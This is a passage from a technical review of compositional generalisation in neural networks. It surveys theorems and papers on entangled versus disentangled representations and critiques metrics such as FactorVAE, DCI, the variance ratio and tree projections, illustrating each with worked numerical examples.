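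Correlations in the training set cause a different failure, which Lippl and Stachenfeld call shortcut bias. In their example, each input has a context and two features. The first feature determines the category in context 1, and the second does in context 2. If the training set leaves out every input whose first feature indicates category 2 and whose second indicates category 1, then category 1 is the right answer for two-thirds of the remaining inputs in context 1, and category 2 for two-thirds of those in context 2. A model that guesses from the context alone is therefore right on two-thirds of the training inputs but wrong on every input that was left out.

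This task requires some conjunctive features, because the model needs to represent which feature goes with which context. Kernel models with strong features for such pairs generalised perfectly, while those with strong features for single parts got every held-out input wrong. Whether fewer conjunctive features are better therefore varies by task, depending on whether the answer is a sum over the parts or a result of how they combine.

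Both failures also occurred in image networks. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained convolutional networks to add pairs of handwritten digits, and trained residual networks and Vision Transformers to add the values assigned to pairs of photos. The predictions for new pairs rose roughly in line with the true sums but were too close to zero. Placing the digits further apart made the convolutional networks' representations less conjunctive and reduced this shrinkage, without systematically changing accuracy on familiar pairs. On the context task, all three types of network did worse than chance on the hardest split and better than chance on the easier ones.

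The distance result is good evidence for the entanglement explanation, because generalisation changed when the experimenters changed how conjunctive the representation was. The evidence isn't perfect, since moving the digits also changes the images.

However, the kernel theory can't explain why joint training hurt the toy network. With fixed features, each target has its own readout, and training one has no effect on the other. The short inputs wouldn't affect the r2 readout either, because they have no r2 label. An unfamiliar r1 would contribute nothing to the scores for r2, so the correct label would score highest. A kernel model with these features would therefore predict r2 perfectly under both separate and joint training. If adding the second target lowered the toy network's accuracy, it must have done so by changing the encoder.

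### When more tasks separate the factors

Other work on learned features suggests that training on more tasks should help separate factors. In *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) prove that a network that performs enough tasks optimally must disentangle the underlying factors. They call a representation disentangled if a linear readout can recover each factor and the directions for different factors are orthogonal.

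In their set-up, each trial has a hidden point with D coordinates. The network receives a series of noisy observations of the point, distorted by a fixed nonlinear function, and answers several yes/no questions at once, each about which side of a straight boundary the point lies on.

The theorem assumes the network gives the correct probability for every question, the observations contain noise, and the boundaries face in enough different directions to span the space, which takes at least D questions. Under these assumptions, the network's internal state must encode the best available estimate of the point. If the output function is sigmoid-shaped, a linear readout can approximately recover this estimate. The directions for different coordinates become orthogonal when there are many more randomly chosen questions than coordinates.

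The proof uses the fact that a calibrated probability reveals a distance. After t observations with noise of size σ, the probability of a "yes" is

Φ(δ√t / σ),

where δ is the distance from the estimated point to the boundary and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If σ/√t is 0.1, an answer of 84% places the estimate 0.1 from the boundary, and 98% places it about 0.2 away. Distances from two non-parallel boundaries determine a position in the plane, much as distances from two walls determine a position in a room. Without noise, the right answer is 0 or 1 at any distance, and the argument breaks down.

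Vafidis and colleagues tested the theorem on recurrent networks, which process the observations one at a time. They trained the networks on points in a square, froze them, and fitted a linear decoder to points from three of its quadrants. In the fourth quadrant, the decoder recovered the coordinates with a median r² of 0.96, compared with 0.97 for a decoder fitted to all four. Performance was poor when there were fewer questions than coordinates. Transformers in the style of GPT-2 performed almost perfectly as soon as the number of questions reached D, and their directions for different coordinates were already nearly orthogonal. Recurrent networks needed more questions.

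Individual units in both kinds of network responded to more than one coordinate, so the representations were not modular in the earlier sense, even though linear decoders transferred well.

Maziarka, Nowak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relationship Between Disentanglement and Multi-Task Learning*, found a similar effect with images. They trained convolutional networks to predict either one or ten random nonlinear functions of factors such as shape, size and position. On three datasets, training on ten functions typically gave clearly higher scores on standard disentanglement measures than training on one. Scores were higher when each function had its own output layers than when all ten shared them. But Maziarka and colleagues found no consistent evidence that disentangled representations improved performance on the tasks, and they didn't test combinations of factors held out from training.

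These results seem to conflict with the toy experiment, where adding a target made things worse. The number of tasks is probably not the main reason, because the toy network has two targets and two factors, which meets the theorem's condition on a simple count. This count is a bit artificial, since each relation has ten unordered values rather than a position on an axis, but each target is also a choice among ten labels, which amounts to several yes/no questions.

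The experiments differ much more in training coverage. Vafidis and colleagues trained their networks on points from the whole square, so the fourth quadrant was new to the decoder but not to the network. The toy network saw r2 together with only one value of r1. The theorem also assumes that the network already gives optimal answers for every point, which includes the success on new combinations that the toy experiment is meant to test. The two findings are compatible because a network has to separate the factors if it does well on several tasks across all combinations, but not if it does well on only a narrow slice of them.

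The type of target matters too. In the toy experiment, the symbol determines the label with certainty, so the best prediction is 0 or 1 and contains no information about distance. This violates the theorem's requirement of noise. Vafidis and colleagues found that the requirement matters in practice, since a recurrent network trained without noise failed to form the two-dimensional map of positions that the others learned. Each toy target also depends on only one factor, whereas each of Maziarka and colleagues' functions depended on all of them. A network trained on a single toy target can therefore drop the other factor, so separate training is a stronger competitor here than in Maziarka and colleagues' study.

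An experiment closer to the toy setting would exclude one quadrant from the network's training as well as the decoder's. If the network still answered correctly in that quadrant, and its accuracy there rose with the number of questions, this would be evidence that multi-task training helps the network handle new combinations as well as organise familiar ones.

### What reliable transfer requires

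Arnas Uselis, Andrea Dittadi and Seong Joon Oh (2026) work backwards from success on unseen combinations. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, they consider a fixed encoder with one linear readout for each factor, which they call a concept. They ask for three things:

- Divisibility: for every combination of concept values, the representation space contains a region that the readouts assign to that combination.
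- Transferability: readouts trained on any permitted training set classify all combinations correctly.
- Stability: readouts trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities for the same input.

The theorem has one version for large sets of combinations and another for small sets. With k binary concepts, the large version allows any set of 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations, just over half of the total. The small version allows any set containing only one combination and the k others that differ from it in a single concept. With two concepts, both versions leave out one of the four combinations, as in the addition example.

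These requirements imply the condition stated earlier, that the representation is a sum of orthogonal parts, one per concept. The proof uses the fact that gradient descent on this kind of loss approaches the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. If the readouts must also agree across training sets, every training point must lie on the edge of the margin. Changing one concept then leaves the scores for the others unchanged and always shifts the representation by the same vector. The weights for a concept must point along that concept's shift, so the shifts for different concepts are orthogonal.

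With two concepts, the four representations must form a rectangle. A slanted parallelogram is also additive, but it isn't enough. Suppose the representation is (0, 0) when neither concept is present, (1, 0) for the first alone, (1, 1) for the second alone and (2, 1) for both. If a readout for the first concept is trained on every point except (1, 1), the widest-margin boundary is the vertical line halfway between (0, 0) and (1, 0), which puts (1, 1) on the wrong side. If the second concept instead moves the representation straight up, to (0, 1) alone and (1, 1) with the first, the boundary is the same but the held-out point (0, 1) falls on the correct side. So additive variation with context is harmless only if it doesn't affect the readout, and training on a few combinations may not ensure this.

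Stability is a stricter requirement than correctness. Suppose a widest-margin readout uses the features of the addition example to decide whether the first part is +1. With c = 0, the held-out pair gets the same score as a training pair. With c = s, it gets a fifth of that score, so the answer is right but the confidence is too low. The answer becomes wrong once c exceeds 2s. A classifier can therefore stay correct with a stronger conjunctive feature than a model that has to output a sum can. This is relevant to the toy experiment because its targets are labels.

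Uselis and colleagues then examined pretrained image encoders, including CLIP and SigLIP, which learn to match images with captions, and DINO, which learns from images alone. The test images varied systematically in concepts such as shape, colour and position. The researchers estimated the part of the representation for each concept value by averaging the representations of all images with that value. The sum of these parts explained 40% to 60% of the variation in the representations, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline.

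They also compared the directions in which concepts change the representation. The average cosine similarity was about 0.53–0.55 within a concept and 0.09–0.12 between different concepts, where 0 means orthogonal. A randomly initialised encoder scored 0.32 between concepts. Training therefore seems to move encoders towards the required geometry, but they remain well short of it, especially on additivity.

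On all three datasets, encoders that were closer to additive also did better on new combinations, as measured by the accuracy of linear readouts trained on 10% of the combinations and tested on another 10%. The way additivity was measured may explain part of this relationship, because the researchers calculated it only in the directions that the readouts use. If each readout responds to its own concept and little else, the representation will look fairly additive in those directions. The readouts had not been trained on the held-out combinations, but the encoders may have been.

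The theorem assumes a fixed encoder, so it does not establish whether training will produce a suitable one. In experiments on synthetic data, Uselis and colleagues found that networks trained from scratch developed additive and orthogonal representations, especially as the number of concepts grew. This fits reasonably well with the multi-task results.

The theorem describes each input by a list of concept values, which is its more serious limitation for relations. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that such a list omits how objects relate to one another and which attributes belong to which object. Their opening illustration contrasts a cat on a person with a person on a cat, but a list of only "cat" and "person" would be the same for both images. The toy experiment fits the framework because it has exactly two slots for relations. A COGS sentence can have any number of relations, and a network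 has to work out which nouns each one connects.

### Computations with intermediate steps

Li (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, gives a condition for compositional generalisation that is not limited to lists of concepts or to linear readouts. Li describes a task as a graph of components, each of which computes a value from earlier values. The whole input may be new at test time, but the inputs to each component must have appeared in training. Li proves that a network is then guaranteed to generalise if its steps match those of the task and, on the training data, each intermediate value in the task corresponds to exactly one internal code. The proof has been verified with the proof checker Lean.

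Li's example has three binary inputs, x1, x2 and x3. The task is to compute z, which is 1 if exactly one of x1 and x2 is 1, and then output 1 if exactly one of z and x3 is 1. Training covers six of the eight inputs and holds out 100 and 110. Suppose a network uses one internal code for z = 1 when it comes from 01 and another when it comes from 10. The network can still fit the training data perfectly, but the code for 10 appears in training only in the input 101, where x3 is 1. On the held-out input 100, the last step receives this code with x3 = 0 for the first time, so its output may be wrong. If the network used a single code for z = 1, the last step would already have learned the right output from the training input 010.

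This is close to the original argument about the table and the house. The extra code records how z was produced, which is irrelevant to the last step, and the variation causes problems only when it gives that step a new input. This also explains why separate inputs are not enough to prevent mixing, since x1, x2 and x3 are perfectly separate here and the network can still mix them in a later layer.

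Li also proves the converse, that guaranteed generalisation requires these conditions, but the proof makes a strong assumption, that a network can guarantee generalisation only if all its components have seen their test inputs in training. The converse follows fairly directly from this assumption. The proof that the conditions are sufficient doesn't need it. That proof's main weakness is that somebody has to know the steps of the task and build a network that follows them, and an ordinary Transformer trained on sentences isn't guaranteed to follow them.

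## How entanglement is measured

Li's condition requires each intermediate value in a task to have exactly one internal code. Most trained networks meet it only partly, so comparing them requires a score. Researchers working on image models developed most existing scores to test whether single dimensions of a vector match single factors. They usually had artificial images whose factors they had chosen. Zheng and Lapata worked with sentences and had no list of factors, so they measured how much the representation of a relation changes between contexts.

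### Scores that need known factors

Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, designed their score for variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short vector (a code) and then reconstruct the image from it. One of their datasets consists of simple shapes that vary in shape, size, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position. Researchers call the score the FactorVAE score, after the model that Kim and Mnih introduced with it. The procedure is:

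1. Choose a factor, such as size. Generate a batch of images that all have the same size, while the other factors vary at random.
2. Compute the code of each image, and divide each dimension by its standard deviation over the whole dataset.
3. Find the dimension that varies least within the batch.
4. Repeat this for many batches. Each batch gives one pair, made up of the dimension that varied least and the factor that stayed constant.
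5. Assign each dimension to the factor it most often appears with. The score is the share of pairs that agree with this assignment.

If one dimension tracks only size, its variance is zero whenever size is constant. A perfectly disentangled code therefore scores 100%, while random guessing among K factors scores 1/K.

Kim and Mnih wanted to fix an earlier score by Irina Higgins and colleagues, in which a linear classifier names the constant factor from the average difference between codes in each dimension. The classifier could identify one factor by elimination, because if the dimensions for all the other factors varied, the remaining factor had to be the constant one. In a test that left out shape, a model with dimensions for position and size but none for orientation still scored 100%. The FactorVAE score prevents this by giving a factor credit only if some dimension varies least when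 that factor is constant.

A high score requires each factor to line up with individual dimensions, which is stricter than the entanglement explanation requires. If the rotated code described earlier has equal variance for relation and context and a rotation of 45 degrees, holding either factor constant leaves both dimensions with the same variance. The score then drops to 50%, which is chance for two factors, even though the rotation does not impair a linear readout.

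Kim and Mnih also point out that their score requires independent factors and examples in which one factor stays constant while the others vary. Such examples may be missing when a dataset covers only some combinations of factor values, as training sets for systematic generalisation do by design.

*A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) proposed three scores when visual inspection was still the standard method: disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI). An experimenter trains a probe to predict every factor from the code and records how much each dimension of the code contributes to each prediction. This gives a matrix of importances R(i, j), for dimension i and factor j, in which no entry is negative and the entries for each factor add up to 1.

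- Disentanglement is about how many factors a dimension serves. For dimension i it is D(i) = 1 − H(P(i)), where P(i) is row i of the matrix, rescaled to add up to 1, and H is its entropy, with the number of factors as the base of the logarithm. A dimension that matters for one factor scores 1, and one that matters equally for all of them scores 0. The overall score weights each dimension by its total importance.
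- Completeness is about how many dimensions a factor needs. The calculation is the same, but for the columns of the matrix and with the number of dimensions as the base.
- Informativeness is the probe's prediction error, so in this original version a lower value is better.

With two factors, a dimension whose importance splits 90 to 10 between them has a disentanglement of 0.53, so even slight sharing lowers the score considerably.

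Like the FactorVAE score, the disentanglement score penalises mixtures that a linear readout can undo. In *DCI-ES*, Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) describe a linear mixture whose dimensions are all equally informative about every factor. A linear probe recovers all the factors perfectly, yet disentanglement is 0. They therefore added a score for explicitness, or ease of use. The experimenter fits increasingly powerful probes and plots their loss against their capacity. Explicitness is 1 if the weakest probe already does as well as any other, and lower if the loss falls only as capacity grows. They also redefined informativeness as 1 minus the prediction error, so that 1 is the best score.

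When the weakest probe is linear and informativeness and explicitness are both 1, the code is an invertible linear transformation of the factors. This property is closer to what a readout needs than high disentanglement is, but it doesn't ensure transfer to new combinations of factors. The slanted parallelogram described earlier, from *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, would score 1 on both measures, but a readout fitted to three of its points can get the fourth wrong.

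### Flaws in the standard scores

*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz, 2023) identifies two ways a score can mislead even if the experimenter cares about single dimensions.

One problem is misalignment. Most scores match each factor separately to its most informative dimension, so they can match two factors to the same dimension. Consider a dataset of blue and yellow squares and circles. In model A, dimension 1 is 0 for blue squares, 1 for yellow circles and random for yellow squares and blue circles, so it predicts both colour and shape with 75% accuracy. Dimension 2 is pure noise. Model B is the same except that dimension 2 predicts shape with 70% accuracy, so shape is still matched to dimension 1. Model B is closer to a disentangled code, because removing the shape information from dimension 1 would leave one dimension for each factor.

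Some common scores nevertheless rank model B lower. The mutual information gap is the difference between how informative the best and second-best dimensions are about a factor. For shape, it falls from 0.19 in model A to 0.07 in model B. The average of disentanglement and completeness also falls. But if importance is measured by chance-corrected accuracy, Eastwood and Williams's formulas show that disentanglement rises from 0 to about 0.16, while completeness falls from 1 to about 0.57. So part of the problem with DCI here is that it averages scores that measure different things. The FactorVAE score avoids this kind of misalignment because it assigns each dimension to only one factor.

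The other flaw is that a score that compares one dimension with one factor at a time can miss information spread over several dimensions. Suppose a factor is 1 exactly when one of two dimensions is 1 and the other is 0, the same function as in Li's example. Neither dimension is informative by itself, but together they determine the factor. The score will not detect this, and neither will a linear probe. The code can then score highly for keeping the factor in its own dimension, even though two other dimensions jointly contain it too.

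Mahon and colleagues propose two replacements. Both first match each factor to a different dimension, choosing the matching with the highest total mutual information. Single-neuron classification measures how accurately the matched dimension alone predicts its factor, corrected for chance. Neuron knockout measures how much less accurately an MLP predicts the factor without the matched dimension. Both scores should be high for a disentangled code.

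The scores were mostly low for models designed to disentangle. A β-VAE trained on images of three-dimensional shapes scored 19.9% on single-neuron classification. A linear classifier with access to every dimension reached 79.0% and an MLP 99.8%, and removing the matched dimension lowered accuracy by only 8.0 points. Mahon and colleagues take this as evidence of distributed, non-linear entanglement. The difference between the linear classifier and the MLP supports that reading, but linear mixing could account for much of the difference between 19.9% and 79.0%. A low knockout score is also ambiguous, because if a code contained a second clean copy of a factor in another dimension, removing the first copy would not lower accuracy even though the factors were not mixed.

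Scores also depend on how many dimensions the code has per factor. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) built codes directly from known factors, so that they could check the scores against a known degree of entanglement. For codes that were linear mixtures of the factors, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 dimensions per factor to about 0.80 with ten, even though the factors were no less mixed. This is a serious problem when measuring entanglement in language models, whose hidden states have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, while an experimenter may have labels for only a few factors.

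Scores from small samples can be even more misleading. The mean correlation coefficient, the most common score in the papers that Joshi and colleagues reviewed, matches each factor to one dimension and averages the correlations. Random noise scored 0.83 when there were as many dimensions as factors and twice as many examples as dimensions. With many dimensions and few examples, some dimension will correlate with any given factor by chance. Joshi and colleagues recommend also reporting each score for a random code of the same size, which takes little effort and would make many published values easier to interpret.

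### The variance ratio

Zheng and Lapata kept the central idea of the FactorVAE score, which is to hold one thing constant and measure what still varies. They hold a predicate in the output constant, such as the term for "in", and let everything else in the sentence change.

Let v(e, y) be the last-layer hidden state from which the model predicts predicate y in example e, and let vᵢ(e, y) be the i-th of its d coordinates. The variance within predicates is

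V_intra = (1/d) Σᵢ E_y [ Var_e ( vᵢ(e, y) ) ].

For each predicate and coordinate, this takes the variance across examples. It then averages over predicates, weighted by how often each occurs, and over coordinates. If context had no effect on the states, V_intra would be zero. The variance between predicates is

V_inter = (1/d) Σᵢ Var_y ( E_e [ vᵢ(e, y) ] ).

V_inter is the variance, across predicates, of each predicate's average state over examples. It is large when predicates have very different typical states. The variance ratio is V_intra / V_inter, and a lower ratio means less entanglement, in the sense of variation with context.

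Computing the ratio does not require knowing which neurons encode which factors. A sequence-to-sequence model predicts each output token from a particular hidden state, so the states for "in" are those at the steps where "in" is the correct output. The formulas then average over all coordinates, not just those that encode the relation.

When both formulas weight predicates by frequency, V_intra and V_inter add up to the total variance of the states, so a ratio of R means that a share R/(1 + R) of the variance lies within predicates. Multiplying all the states by a constant does not change the ratio. For random noise, the ratio is roughly N, the number of examples per predicate, because averaging N noisy states divides their variance by N. Noise therefore looks extremely entangled by this measure, whereas the mean correlation coefficient tends to give it a good score.

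Zheng and Lapata compared a Transformer with their own model, Dangle, which re-encodes the input at each output step. On CFQ, both used RoBERTa, a pretrained encoder.

| Dataset and model | Training: within | Training: between | Training: ratio | Test: within | Test: between | Test: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COGS, Transformer | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| COGS, Dangle | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
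| CFQ, Transformer | 0.25 | 1.13 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| CFQ, Dangle | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.08 |

Dangle has the lower ratio in all four comparisons, and every ratio is higher at test than in training. Both patterns fit the entanglement explanation.

The separate variances are more informative than the ratios. On COGS, the Transformer's within-predicate variance rises only from 0.24 to 0.28 at test, while the variance between predicates falls from 0.64 to 0.44. If the between-predicate variance had stayed at its training value, the test ratio would have been 0.44 instead of 0.63. So most of the ratio's increase comes from the typical states of different predicates moving closer together rather than from each predicate's states spreading out. On CFQ, Dangle's typical states for different predicates are closer together than the Transformer's, but its states for any one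 predicate hardly vary.

The ratio doesn't show which part of the context causes the variation, because nesting depth, nouns and sentence length all change together. V_inter can also be distorted if the predicates occur in different contexts. For example, if "in" mostly occurred in short sentences and "on" in long ones, their average states could differ because of length, and V_inter would include this difference as if it came from the predicates.

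### Plotting the states of three prepositions

Zheng and Lapata also plotted the states directly. They trained both models on a version of COGS in which prepositional phrases nest up to four deep, then tested them at depth 5. They projected the hidden states used to predict "in", "on" and "beside" onto a plane with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points close together. Each marker's shape shows the preposition, and its colour shows the position in the nesting.

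On the training sentences, the Transformer's states for each preposition are more scattered than Dangle's. On the test sentences, its states no longer form separate groups by preposition, while Dangle's still do. The plot illustrates the proposed failure, in which one more level of nesting changes how the Transformer represents a preposition such as "in".

t-SNE plots are weak evidence about geometry. t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods much better than distances, so the width of a cluster or the gap between two clusters may mean little. The layout also depends on a setting for the number of neighbours and, often, on the random starting position. More importantly, two groups can overlap in the plot even when a linear classifier can separate them in the full space. If context accounts for most of the distance between states, t-SNE will tend to group them by context, even if the relation is perfectly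 readable along another direction. Fitting a linear classifier to the original hidden states would test more directly whether the relation is readable.

### When the ratio misleads

The variance ratio has the same weakness. Suppose "in" has the states (1, 0) and (1, 2) in two contexts, and "on" has (−1, 0) and (−1, 2).

- Within each predicate, the first coordinate never changes and the second has a variance of 1. The average over the two coordinates gives V_intra = 0.5.
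- The average states are (1, 1) for "in" and (−1, 1) for "on". Their variance is 1 in the first coordinate and 0 in the second, so V_inter = 0.5.

The ratio is 1, which is worse than any value in the table, yet the sign of the first coordinate always identifies the relation. Moving the second context from 2 to 20 raises the ratio to 100 but makes the relation no harder to read. These four states form a rectangle, the arrangement that *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* identifies as suitable for transfer.

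The ratio can also be low when two relations are not linearly separable. For example, on a single coordinate, "in" might be at −1 or 1 depending on context, "on" at 0 or 2, and "beside" at 19 or 21. If all six states are equally frequent, V_intra is 1 and V_inter is about 85, so the ratio is about 0.01, as low as Dangle's training value on CFQ. But the states of "in" and "on" alternate along the line, so no linear readout can separate them. The ratio is low only because "beside" is far from both, which inflates V_inter.

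The ratio also doesn't separate additive variation from the non-additive term m(r, c). In the rectangle, changing the context adds 2 to the second coordinate for both relations. Exchanging the two states of "on" gives it (−1, 2) in the first context and (−1, 0) in the second, so changing the context now adds 2 for "in" and subtracts 2 for "on". The ratio is still 1 because the formulas don't use the identity of the context, but a linear readout can no longer recover the context.

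One fix is to calculate the ratio only along the directions that the readout uses. In the rectangle, the readout uses the first coordinate, where V_intra is 0 and V_inter is 1, so the ratio is 0. The ratio then describes the representation together with a particular readout, which is arguably what the entanglement explanation is about.

Another difficulty is that Zheng and Lapata measure the ratio in the last layer before the prediction. Training directly changes the states for "in" in this layer so that they give "in" a higher score and competing predicates lower scores. This tends to separate the states of different predicates and so lower the ratio. A model that predicts more accurately or confidently, for whatever reason, is therefore likely to have a lower ratio.

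Errors also raise the ratio almost automatically. Suppose the readout uses a single coordinate, in which correct states for "in" are at 1 and correct states for "on" are at −1, and a share q of each ends up at the other's position. The ratio is then

4q(1 − q) / (1 − 2q)².

An error rate of 5% gives a ratio of 0.23, and 10% gives 0.56. A higher ratio at test may therefore be partly due to the model making more errors there. This problem affects the training comparison on COGS (0.37 against 0.26) less if both models fit the training set almost perfectly, although they may still differ in confidence.

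Measuring earlier layers would weaken the link with accuracy, but in those layers the model's procedure does not determine which state represents the relation. For "the table in a house", it could be the state of "table", "in", "house" or some combination of them. The experimenter would have to choose, so the ratio would lose its main convenience.

### Intervening on activations

All the scores so far measure how activations vary with factors. They don't show what would happen if someone changed one factor's representation and left the rest of the network alone.

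Mueller, Lee and colleagues tested this in *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), using two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject domain, then used sparse autoencoders, which convert a hidden state into a longer vector of features, most of them zero. The features had high DCI scores for disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness. Only completeness was low, because each concept was spread over several features.

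The researchers then picked the feature that correlated best with each concept value (such as "past tense" or "positive sentiment") and set it to five times its highest training activation. A probe on the model's final layer measured how the log-odds of every value changed. Write Δ(i, j) for the size of the change in value j after an intervention on the feature for value i. The two scores are

selectivity of feature i = Δ(i, i) / Σⱼ Δ(i, j)
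independence of value i = Δ(i, i) / Σⱼ Δ(j, i),

where j runs over the values of all the other concepts. A selective feature affects little besides its own value, and an independent value responds little to the features of other concepts. Neither score has an upper limit of 1.

Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across autoencoders and models, and average independence from 0.23 to 0.76. At a selectivity of 0.25, the unintended changes add up to four times the intended one, but that total covers several other values. If there are seven to nine of them, a typical unintended change is only about half the size of the intended one, which is still a lot of interference for features that had scored well on disentanglement.

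Mueller and colleagues also changed two features at once. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98 in every case. The features hardly interacted, but changing them still had broad side effects on unrelated concepts.

These interventions provide better evidence about causes than the variance ratio does, but they have limits. Five times the highest activation is far outside the network's normal range, so some of the side effects may not occur in ordinary use. The study also tested whether an experimenter can control concepts separately, not whether a readout fails on held-out combinations. Activation patching, described earlier for the toy experiment, suits that question better because it inserts states that the network itself produced.

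The table compares the main measures. It leaves out three others. Span contextual invariance measures how a phrase's representation depends on its context, and homomorphism error measures how it depends on the phrase's parts. The third is a score based on the Jacobian, the matrix of a network's derivatives.

| Measure | What it needs | Sense of entanglement | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE score | Known, independent factors, and batches with one factor constant | Factors share dimensions | Whether a linear readout can undo the mixing; information spread jointly over several dimensions |
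| DCI disentanglement and completeness | Known factors, and a probe that gives importances | Factors share dimensions, or one factor occupies several | Whether a linear readout can undo the mixing; mixing in codes with many more dimensions than factors |
| Informativeness and explicitness | Known factors, and probes of increasing capacity | Factors are hard for a readout to recover | Whether a readout fitted to some combinations works on others |
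| Single-neuron classification and neuron knockout | Known factors, each matched to its own dimension | Factors share dimensions, including through non-linear codes | The difference between harmful mixing and harmless rotation or duplication |
| Variance ratio | The correct output tokens and the states that predict them | A representation varies with context | Whether the variation affects the readout, and whether it is additive |
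| Four-part split of the hidden states | States for every combination of two factors | A representation varies with context, with the non-additive part separate | Whether the variation affects the readout |
| Steering selectivity and independence | Known concepts, a feature for each, and control of activations | Changing one concept's representation affects other concepts | Effects at normal activation strengths, and errors on new combinations |
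| Activation patching | Matched pairs of inputs, and control of activations | Variation with context changes the prediction | Joint effects of several states, unless the experimenter also patches them together |

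## Whether the measures predict generalisation

The entanglement explanation predicts that networks with less entangled representations will do better on held-out combinations. Researchers can test this by training many networks, measuring how entangled each one's representations are, and comparing the results with accuracy. A strong correlation could help an engineer choose between networks without a test set of new combinations. But it wouldn't show that lower entanglement causes better generalisation, because whatever makes the networks differ could affect both entanglement and accuracy. The networks in the main studies differ in training time, random initialisation, the amount of noise in their training data, or the variety of that data, and each of these differences leaves different alternative explanations open.

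### Tree projections

*Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) measures whether a Transformer encoder builds its representation of a sentence phrase by phrase. A network that did this strictly would compute the vector for "red apples" from only the vectors for "red" and "apples", so the vector would be the same whatever the rest of the sentence said.

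They compute two vectors for a phrase p in a sentence S. The contextual vector v(p, S) is the sum of the final hidden states of the phrase's words when the encoder processes the whole sentence. The context-free vector ṽ(p) comes from a second run, in which a mask stops those words from attending to anything outside the phrase. Span contextual invariance (SCI) is the distance between the two:

SCI(S, p) = 1 − cos( v(p, S), ṽ(p) ).

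Despite the name, a lower value means the phrase is more invariant. The mask can also start at a later layer, which lets some context through. Murty and colleagues chose this layer by comparing the results with correct syntax trees, so the method isn't fully independent of syntax.

A binary tree splits a sentence in two, then keeps splitting each part in two until only single words remain. The tree projection is the tree whose phrases have the lowest total SCI. A parsing algorithm finds this tree approximately. The tree score is the average total SCI of a random tree minus the total SCI of the projection. For example, "old boats sink" has two possible trees, one that groups "old boats" and one that groups "boats sink". If these phrases have SCI values of 0.1 and 0.5, the projection groups "old boats", and the score is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2.

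Murty and colleagues prove that the error of the best tree-structured approximation to the encoder is at most the lowest total SCI. A large enough tree-structured network can output the context-free vector for every phrase, because that vector depends only on the phrase. This network's error equals the total SCI, so the best such network's error can't be higher.

The tree score measures whether context disturbs some groupings less than others, though, which isn't quite the same as measuring entanglement. The score is 0 even for an encoder that ignores context, because every phrase then has an SCI of zero and all trees have the same total SCI. The score can also rise as context matters more. If the two SCI values above increased to 0.4 and 0.9, the score would rise to 0.25.

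The experiments used COGS, GeoQuery (questions about US geography) and M-PCFGSET (nested instructions for rearranging lists). Seven of eight encoders became more tree-like during training, and on COGS and M-PCFGSET the projections moved closer to the correct syntax. Murty and colleagues also added noise to one word and measured how far another word's state moved. In six of the eight encoders, the state moved further when the two words were in the same phrase of the projection than when they were the same distance apart but in different phrases. When the phrases came from random trees instead, being in the same phrase made little difference.

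Murty and colleagues trained a four-layer encoder on COGS and GeoQuery with five random seeds and saved checkpoints at regular intervals. On both datasets, accuracy on held-out combinations had a higher rank correlation with the tree score than with accuracy on ordinary test sentences. They left M-PCFGSET out of this comparison because ordinary accuracy already predicted held-out accuracy perfectly there. They suggest using the tree score to choose between checkpoints with similar ordinary accuracy.

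Most of the data points are snapshots of the same few networks at different times. On COGS, the tree score and held-out accuracy both rise during training, so anything else that rises steadily, such as the number of training steps, would also correlate with accuracy. Ordinary accuracy is also a fairly weak baseline if it gets close to 100% early on, because it then hardly differs between checkpoints. GeoQuery is a harder test because its four-layer encoder was the only one that didn't become more tree-like over time, so a shared upward trend can't easily explain the correlation there.

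### Two phases of training

Conklin and Smith (2024), in *Representations as Language*, also follow networks through training, but with measures from information theory. They divide each dimension of the encoder's hidden states into equal-width bins and calculate the entropy of the resulting distribution. Entropy is high when the states spread evenly across the bins and low when they fall into only a few. Averaging over dimensions gives four measures:

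- Information is the entropy of all the states together.
- Variation is the average entropy of the states that share a label, such as all occurrences of one word. It is low if the word has nearly the same state in every context.
- Regularity is information minus variation.
- Disentanglement is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the states with one label and all the others. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

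Variation plays much the same role as the within-predicate variance in the variance ratio. All four measures treat each dimension separately, so they can miss differences that appear only when dimensions are combined. A label can be a word, a part of speech, or a bigram (a pair of adjacent words), and the choice matters a great deal.

Conklin and Smith trained small Transformers on CFQ and on SLOG, another dataset that maps sentences to logical formulas. The medium-sized network trained on CFQ fitted its training data almost perfectly by step 1,000. During this first phase, the states of different words and different parts of speech moved apart, while bigrams became less distinct. In the second, much longer phase, the states used less of the available space, bigrams became more distinct again, and regularity for words fell. *Information Structure in Mappings* (Conklin, 2025) reports that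 accuracy on held-out combinations did not begin to rise until about 10,000 steps after the network had fitted its training data.

So generalisation improved while the states of words were becoming more dependent on context, whereas a simple version of the entanglement explanation would predict the opposite. Conklin suggests that when a word's states form tight, separate clusters for different contexts, the decoder can interpret the word correctly in a wider range of sentences. This might be right, but a cluster for one pair of words looks a lot like a conjunctive feature, which should help only when the pair is familiar. Such clusters could still help on CFQ, because its test questions may well contain many familiar pairs inside larger new combinations.

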